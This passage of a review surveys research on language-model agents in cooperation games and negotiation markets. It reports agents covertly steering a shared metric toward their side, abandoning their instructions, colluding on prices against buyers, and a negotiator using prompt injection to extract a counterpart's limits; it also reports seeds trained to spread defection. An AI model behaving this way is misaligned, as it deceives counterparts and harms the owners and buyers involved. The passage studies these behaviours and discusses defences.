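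Small groups also let group-minded users end up together by chance. If 40% of users are group-minded, a group-minded user's three partners will all be group-minded about 6% of the time. Such groups do well, and others copy them. With 63 partners, a group made up entirely of group-minded users practically never forms by chance.

The group-minded strategies also differed between models. In the four-player public goods game, Gemini's were on average closest to a rule that cooperates only if all three other players did in the previous round. Those from Claude and GPT were closer to a rule that cooperates if at least one other player did. A single defector would therefore stop a typical Gemini strategy from cooperating, while a typical Claude or GPT strategy would keep cooperating and be exploited.

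Willis and colleagues gave these populations no reputations, contracts or means of punishment. They conclude that large deployments may need such institutions. Tewolde and colleagues' results with contracts and mediators support this, although their groups were much smaller.

### Groups that vote on their own limits

Members can also create an institution themselves. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, let language-model agents make and enforce a fishing norm. In each round, the agents decide how much effort to put into fishing. They can pay to punish another agent, and they see how well some of the others are doing. Each agent then proposes a norm in a sentence or two, and the group votes. Everyone sees the winning norm before the next round.

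The agents do not know how the lake works and must infer it from the results. A run ends when the fish run out or any agent starves, so fishing too little can also end it.

Gupta and colleagues started groups with altruistic members, selfish members or a mixture. A selfish agent might begin with the belief "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant", but could later revise it. When fish regrew slowly, larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o lasted longer if they started out altruistic, while smaller models collapsed early however they started. When fish regrew quickly, DeepSeek-R1 often reached the limit of 50 rounds, even when it started out selfish, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o lasted around 30.

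The researchers then tested three of the models without voting, without information about others' success, or without either. Groups that could vote but lacked this information lasted 27.1 rounds on average. Groups with only the information lasted 17.6 rounds, and groups with neither lasted 16.2. Voting without the information worked especially well for groups that started selfish, which lasted 38.2 rounds. Gupta and colleagues suggest that selfish agents who see others' earnings imitate short-term winners. Copying successful agents caused much the same problem in Willis and colleagues' large groups.

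Voting did not help every model. With voting alone, GPT-4o lasted only 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the other two models.

These groups contained selfish members but no newcomers and no agent committed to exploiting the rest. An exploiter could vote for a strict limit and then ignore it. The group would then depend on members willing to give up some of their own resources to punish it. In an open system, one builder could also enter enough agents to win the vote.

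### Adding dependable cooperators

A designer who cannot keep exploiters out could add agents that keep cooperating. In *SODE* (2026), Jung, Oh and colleagues tested this in groups of five agents. In each episode, every pair played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers instructed two of the five agents to cooperate by default, retaliate only briefly, if at all, after a defection, and not defect just because the game was ending. They told the other three only to maximise their own score.

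The effect on those three depended on the model. Their cooperation rose by an average of 9 percentage points in models trained to reason before answering (14 for Qwen3-8B, 12 for a small DeepSeek-R1 model and 1 for Olmo-3-7B). It fell by an average of 10 points in ordinary instruction-tuned models (9 for Gemma 3 12B and 12 for Llama 3.1 8B). Adding dependable cooperators could therefore make some groups less cooperative.

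None of these societies contained an agent instructed to exploit others. Jung and colleagues tested exploitation separately by pairing each model with the extortionate and generous programs that Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had used with students. Reasoning models cooperated 29 points more with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones, while instruction-tuned models cooperated almost equally with both. Llama was 28 points more likely to cooperate after its partner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation.

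Reminding Qwen that the best move in one round may not give the best total increased its difference between generous and extortionate partners from 53 points to 80. The same reminder did not help Llama. The test had only two players, so it does not show whether the dependable cooperators could keep a group cooperating if one member were an extortioner.

### Training an agent to persuade others

Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, trained an agent to argue for cooperation. In their main game, two teams of five play ten rounds. Team members speak in turn, then decide by majority vote whether to cooperate. Each team gets 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one team defects, it gets 6 and the other loses 6. The fifth, eighth and tenth rounds count 3, 5 and 10 times as much.

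The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on cooperative arguments written by a larger model, Kimi-K2, and called the result a seed agent. One seed among four unmodified Qwen agents raised the team's cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%, and five seeds raised it to 95.6%. When a single seed could announce its vote but give no reasons, the rate reached only 38%, so most of the effect came from the seed's arguments.

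The effect partly persisted after the seed was removed. In teams that had reached stable cooperation with one seed, replacing it with an ordinary agent reduced cooperation from 92.6% to 64.3%.

The seed's teammates were undecided rather than hostile, but the opposing team was an exploiter. Hsing and colleagues state that it defected in every round of their main experiments. Against such an opponent, a team that always defects loses 75 points over the game, and a team that always cooperates loses 150 while the exploiter gains 150. If the exploiter did always defect, the seed succeeded by persuading its own team to accept exploitation. But the paper also implies that the two teams' combined score was sometimes positive, which is impossible if one of them always defects.

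A seed might argue this way because of its training. Hsing and colleagues asked for examples in which the agent stayed cooperative after being exploited, and filtered out those that contained reasoning about retaliation. The seed therefore spreads unconditional cooperation, which leaves a population open to defectors. Training a seed to argue for cooperation with cooperators and for measured retaliation against everyone else would suit an open system better.

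The same method can also spread defection. Hsing and colleagues trained another seed on arguments for defecting and placed it in a group of unmodified Llama agents. Cooperation fell from 62% to 13%.

### Group size, talk and the choice of exploiter

Larger groups did worse in Willis and colleagues' simulations but better in Hsing and colleagues' game. In the game, one cooperative seed raised cooperation to between 36% and 80% in groups of five, depending on the story told about the game, and to at least 98% in groups of ten or fifteen. The difference is probably that the game's players could talk. A seed could address all its teammates at once, and those it convinced could repeat the argument. The programs in Willis and colleagues' simulations could not speak, so adding members only diluted each one's influence.

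Private conversations spread cooperation less well than speeches to a whole team. Hsing and colleagues placed seeds in a simulated world of 100 agents that meet in pairs and trade two kinds of food to survive. Without seeds, neutral agents completed 35% of their trades with one another. They completed 30% when seeds made up 40% of the population and 38% when seeds made up half. Agents that failed at most of their early trades became more selfish, often before they had met enough seeds to make them more cooperative. This test is more relevant to open systems than the team game because agents from different companies will often deal in pairs.

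An agent instructed to exploit others is also a poor substitute for one built to do so. In the same trading world, Hsing and colleagues gave 100 trained seeds and 100 unmodified agents the same instructions to be selfish exploiters. The seeds still completed 91.5% of their trades, compared with 21.6% for the unmodified agents, so the seeds' training largely outweighed the instructions. A model with strong cooperative habits may likewise exploit others less than instructed in an experiment, which would make the group look more robust than it is.

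Most of these experiments used small or older models, and most of the games were short. The trading world ran for 100 steps, but no other game lasted more than 50 rounds. GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models tested, played only five rounds. In a game that short, ordinary agents have little time to recover from early exploitation, and a patient exploiter has little reason to build a reputation first.

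## Language-model agents bargaining in open markets

In the games of the last section, every agent knew the payoffs. In a market, buyers and sellers rarely know each other's price limits, so neither can easily tell who gained more from a deal. One side may do better because it demanded more, bargained more skilfully, or manipulated the other side's agent. A fairness norm can address some of these causes much better than others.

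### What tougher demands earn

*Project Swap* (2026) describes a book exchange among employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. People in six offices each brought in a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. A Claude agent then haggled for each of them on an open trading floor. Anthropic later re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions.

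According to the French technology site Clubic, 201 employees took part. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to make sure everyone went home with a book. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless ones. But ruthless agents scored only 0.02 points higher than cooperative ones on a measure based on Claude's ranking of the books for each person. Agents running the stronger model, Opus, scored 0.12 points higher than those running the smaller Haiku.

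The cooperative agents' owners may have lost even less from the concessions than the score implies. Participants also ranked ten books themselves, and the agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. So when an agent held out for the book it ranked higher, its owner would have preferred the other one about four times in ten, though the agents were probably more reliable when two books were far apart in the ranking. Anthropic attributes the market's shortcomings mostly to the agents' limited knowledge of their owners, and less to how they traded.

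A book exchange is an easy test because people with different tastes can both gain from a swap. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had agents trade for money. In December 2025, 69 employees in San Francisco let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. Each employee had a budget of $100, and the agents closed deals without asking the employees first. In the market whose deals the employees actually carried out, the agents made 186 sales worth just over $4,000.

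Some owners had asked their agents to bargain in a friendly way and others had asked them to bargain hard. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of the difference came from the higher asking prices their owners had set beforehand. Allowing for this, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on sellers' prices or their chance of a sale, and aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less. With 69 participants, a small effect could easily have gone undetected.

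Both experiments used only Claude agents, so they measure how ruthless Claude becomes when told to be. Claude's training may have softened its bargaining, as training did for Hsing and colleagues' seed agents. A builder who wants a ruthless agent can choose another model or write better instructions.

Instructions had a larger effect when competitors wrote them. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition run at MIT in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so no entrant could gain by using a stronger one. Each agent negotiated with every other over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations.

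The researchers had another model score each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and competitive tactics). Warm agents reached agreement more often, and their counterparts rated them more highly. In the lease and job negotiations, where the parties could trade concessions on several issues, warm agents also earned more points overall. But they got less out of each deal they reached than colder agents did. Dominant agents got more out of each deal, though they created less value for the two sides together.

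Suppose a warm agent closes 80% of its negotiations at 50 points each, while a colder one closes 60% at 60 points. The warm agent averages 40 points and the colder one 36. The extra deals outweigh the worse terms because agents earn nothing when talks fail. If the warm agent closed only 70%, it would average 35 and fall behind. An agent therefore gives up less by being fair where talks often break down than where a deal is almost certain and only the price is in question.

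Warmth and dominance did not work against each other in the competition, so a builder can make an agent both friendly and firm in its demands. This combination suits a fair agent, which should be pleasant to deal with but still refuse bad terms, though an exploiter can use it too.

### Greater skill, and losers who do not notice

In Project Deal, Anthropic secretly ran four versions of the market at once. Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two of them. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5 instead, then the company's smallest model. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku.

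Opus also got better prices. Anthropic compared 161 items that sold in at least two of the four versions. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. So the same item would cost about $5.13 more with Opus selling to Haiku than with Haiku selling to Opus, which is about a quarter of the average price of $20.05. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

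The participants did not notice. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, both almost exactly at the midpoint of 4. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 preferred the Haiku results. Coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

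Baronchelli (2026) explains this in *Who governs the swarm?* by pointing out that people could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got. The bike's owner would have seen a sale at $38, and only the parallel market showed that $65 was possible.

Experience would not help most sellers much. Suppose a seller knows the usual price of comparable items, and actual prices vary around it with a standard deviation of $10. The seller would need about 56 sales to distinguish an average shortfall of $2.68 a sale from chance, using the usual test of two standard errors. In the real market, the average participant made between five and six deals, counting both purchases and sales.

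This is a serious problem for tit-for-tat, refusing low offers and reputation systems, which all depend on victims noticing a breach. If Project Deal's participants had used these fairness ratings to review one another's agents, the agents that got better prices would have had the same reputation as those that got worse ones.

The operator of a market can more easily detect such a gap because it sees every deal. It could compare the prices different models get for similar goods, or replay some negotiations with the models swapped, as Anthropic did. The operator would then have to be trustworthy, as would the mediators and deposit holders in earlier sections.

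### Manipulating the other agent

The agent that claimed the most value in the MIT competition used prompt injection, which means placing text in a message so that the model reading it treats the text as an instruction. It manipulated the other agent into revealing its bargaining position, then pressed for the best terms that position allowed. Vaccaro and colleagues mention that its creator worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations.

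Unlike the people in Project Deal, this agent's counterparts reacted. Their ratings put it in the bottom 4% of all agents, and it did not win overall because the competition counted those ratings. In an open market, the agent could escape its low ratings by returning under another name, which current identity schemes for AI agents do little to prevent.

High ratings do not prove equal treatment either. The overall winner analysed its position step by step before negotiating and had safeguards against revealing that analysis. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and claimed more value for itself than 93% of agents did, yet its counterparts rated it higher than 97% of agents. It was also among the best at creating value for both sides, so its partners may have been satisfied with a small share of a large gain.

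Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) studied manipulation by sellers. In this simulated market, customers' agents look for businesses, talk to the businesses' agents and pay the one they choose. Some businesses used tactics ranging from invented awards and credentials to prompt injection. Prompt injection led GPT-4o and two small open-weight models to send all their payments to the manipulative businesses, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the attacks. The models also tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave a quick reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better quality. A business can exploit this tendency by replying quickly, without making false claims.

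Newer models are better at recognising lies, at least when they can compare sources. In one test from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four sources. One source lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a source might lie. The reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict an honest one. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

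A buyer's agent could use this ability to compare claims from several sellers. It would help less in a private negotiation with one seller, where nobody else reports on the same facts. Anthropic also points out that agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose" and no court to appeal to, so even an agent that detects a lie may have no way to punish the liar.

### What a fairness norm can address

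Tougher demands are the easiest case because they are visible in the offer. An agent with a standard of fairness can compare the offer with that standard and, under the rules for refusing unfair offers, refuse it or accept it only some of the time.

But an exploiter can propose a standard that looks neutral and favours its own side. In another of Anthropic's tests, three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to let a performance test decide. In one of them, the agent assigned to Rust favoured such a test because Rust would probably win, and its reasoning included a warning not to be seen as "metric shopping". The other agents accepted the result and abandoned their instructions. A norm could require agents to agree on the measure before they learn which side it favours, but that was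 hardly possible here because every agent already knew its language.

Greater skill is harder to address because a skilled agent need not break any rule of conduct. A norm could instead prescribe how to divide the gain. In the bike sale, the buyer announced a budget of up to $100. Suppose the bike was worth that much to the buyer and the seller would have accepted as little as $30. An even split of the $70 gain gives a price of $65. At $38, the seller gains $8 and the buyer gains $62. But nobody can apply this norm without knowing both limits, and each side has a reason to misstate its own.

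The way a market is designed can make bargaining skill matter less. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that markets of AI agents could worsen inequality, and consider auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly. In one common type of auction, buyers submit sealed bids and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Each buyer then does best by bidding what the item is worth to it. If one buyer values a bike at $70 and another at $65, the first gets it for $65 whichever model represents the seller. But an auction needs competing bidders, and each agent still has to know what its owner wants.

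Publishing past prices would also help weaker agents recognise a bad deal, but it can help sellers collude. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a game where each sold the same kind of goods to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. The sellers' cooperation came at the expense of buyers, who had no say. A market could publish only delayed averages of completed sales, which would show buyers the usual price while making it harder for sellers to match one another.

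A norm can forbid manipulation outright, since no reasonable standard of fairness permits taking control of the other side's agent. The ban is hard to enforce because the manipulated agent can't be relied on to report what happened, so someone else would have to inspect the messages. If the inspector found manipulation, the market could cancel the deal and keep the offender's deposit. Until a market has such an inspector, an agent's best protection is technical. It should treat everything a counterpart writes as a claim to check, never as an instruction, and keep its owner's limits out of any text it might reveal.

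### Standards that developers are drafting

In late 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was preparing negotiation standards for its agents. According to Clubic's account of the report, the company was asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other party. It also wanted to decide when an agent should consult its user during a negotiation, and how wary the agent should be of another company's agent without becoming paranoid. The information came from two unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

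The company had also considered having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Clubic compares this with the mandate in French civil law, under which a representative cannot exceed the powers its client has granted. If counterparties could read part of this document, they would learn something about the agent's aims before dealing with it, which would make the agent much like Gauthier's translucent agents. The owner's price limit would have to stay hidden from counterparties.

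Lawyers are a useful model for bargaining agents because they owe loyalty to one side but still have duties towards the other. A lawyer may press for a high price but may not forge a document. Similar standards for agents would therefore apply mainly to manipulation and perhaps to extreme demands. They would not remove the advantage of having a more skilled agent, which developers have a commercial reason to preserve. OpenAI offers its personal agents, which run on GPT-6 Astra, only to subscribers on certain paid plans. Vaccaro told the Financial Times that such agents could help people who could never afford a negotiator, but could widen inequalities in bargaining power if wealthy people get the best ones first.

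One developer's standards also bind only its own agents, so compliance would be partial from the start. Project Swap suggests that agents built on the same company's models lose little when they are instructed to cooperate with each other. Neither of Anthropic's markets included a rival company's agent designed to manipulate, and a courteous but poorly defended agent could lose the most against such an opponent.

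Baronchelli also argues that a user who authorises an agent to make deals has not authorised the going prices and standard terms that emerge from thousands of such deals, and has nobody to challenge about them. France's competition authority addressed part of this problem in July 2026, when it called for open standards for commerce between agents so that no dominant company could set the rules alone.
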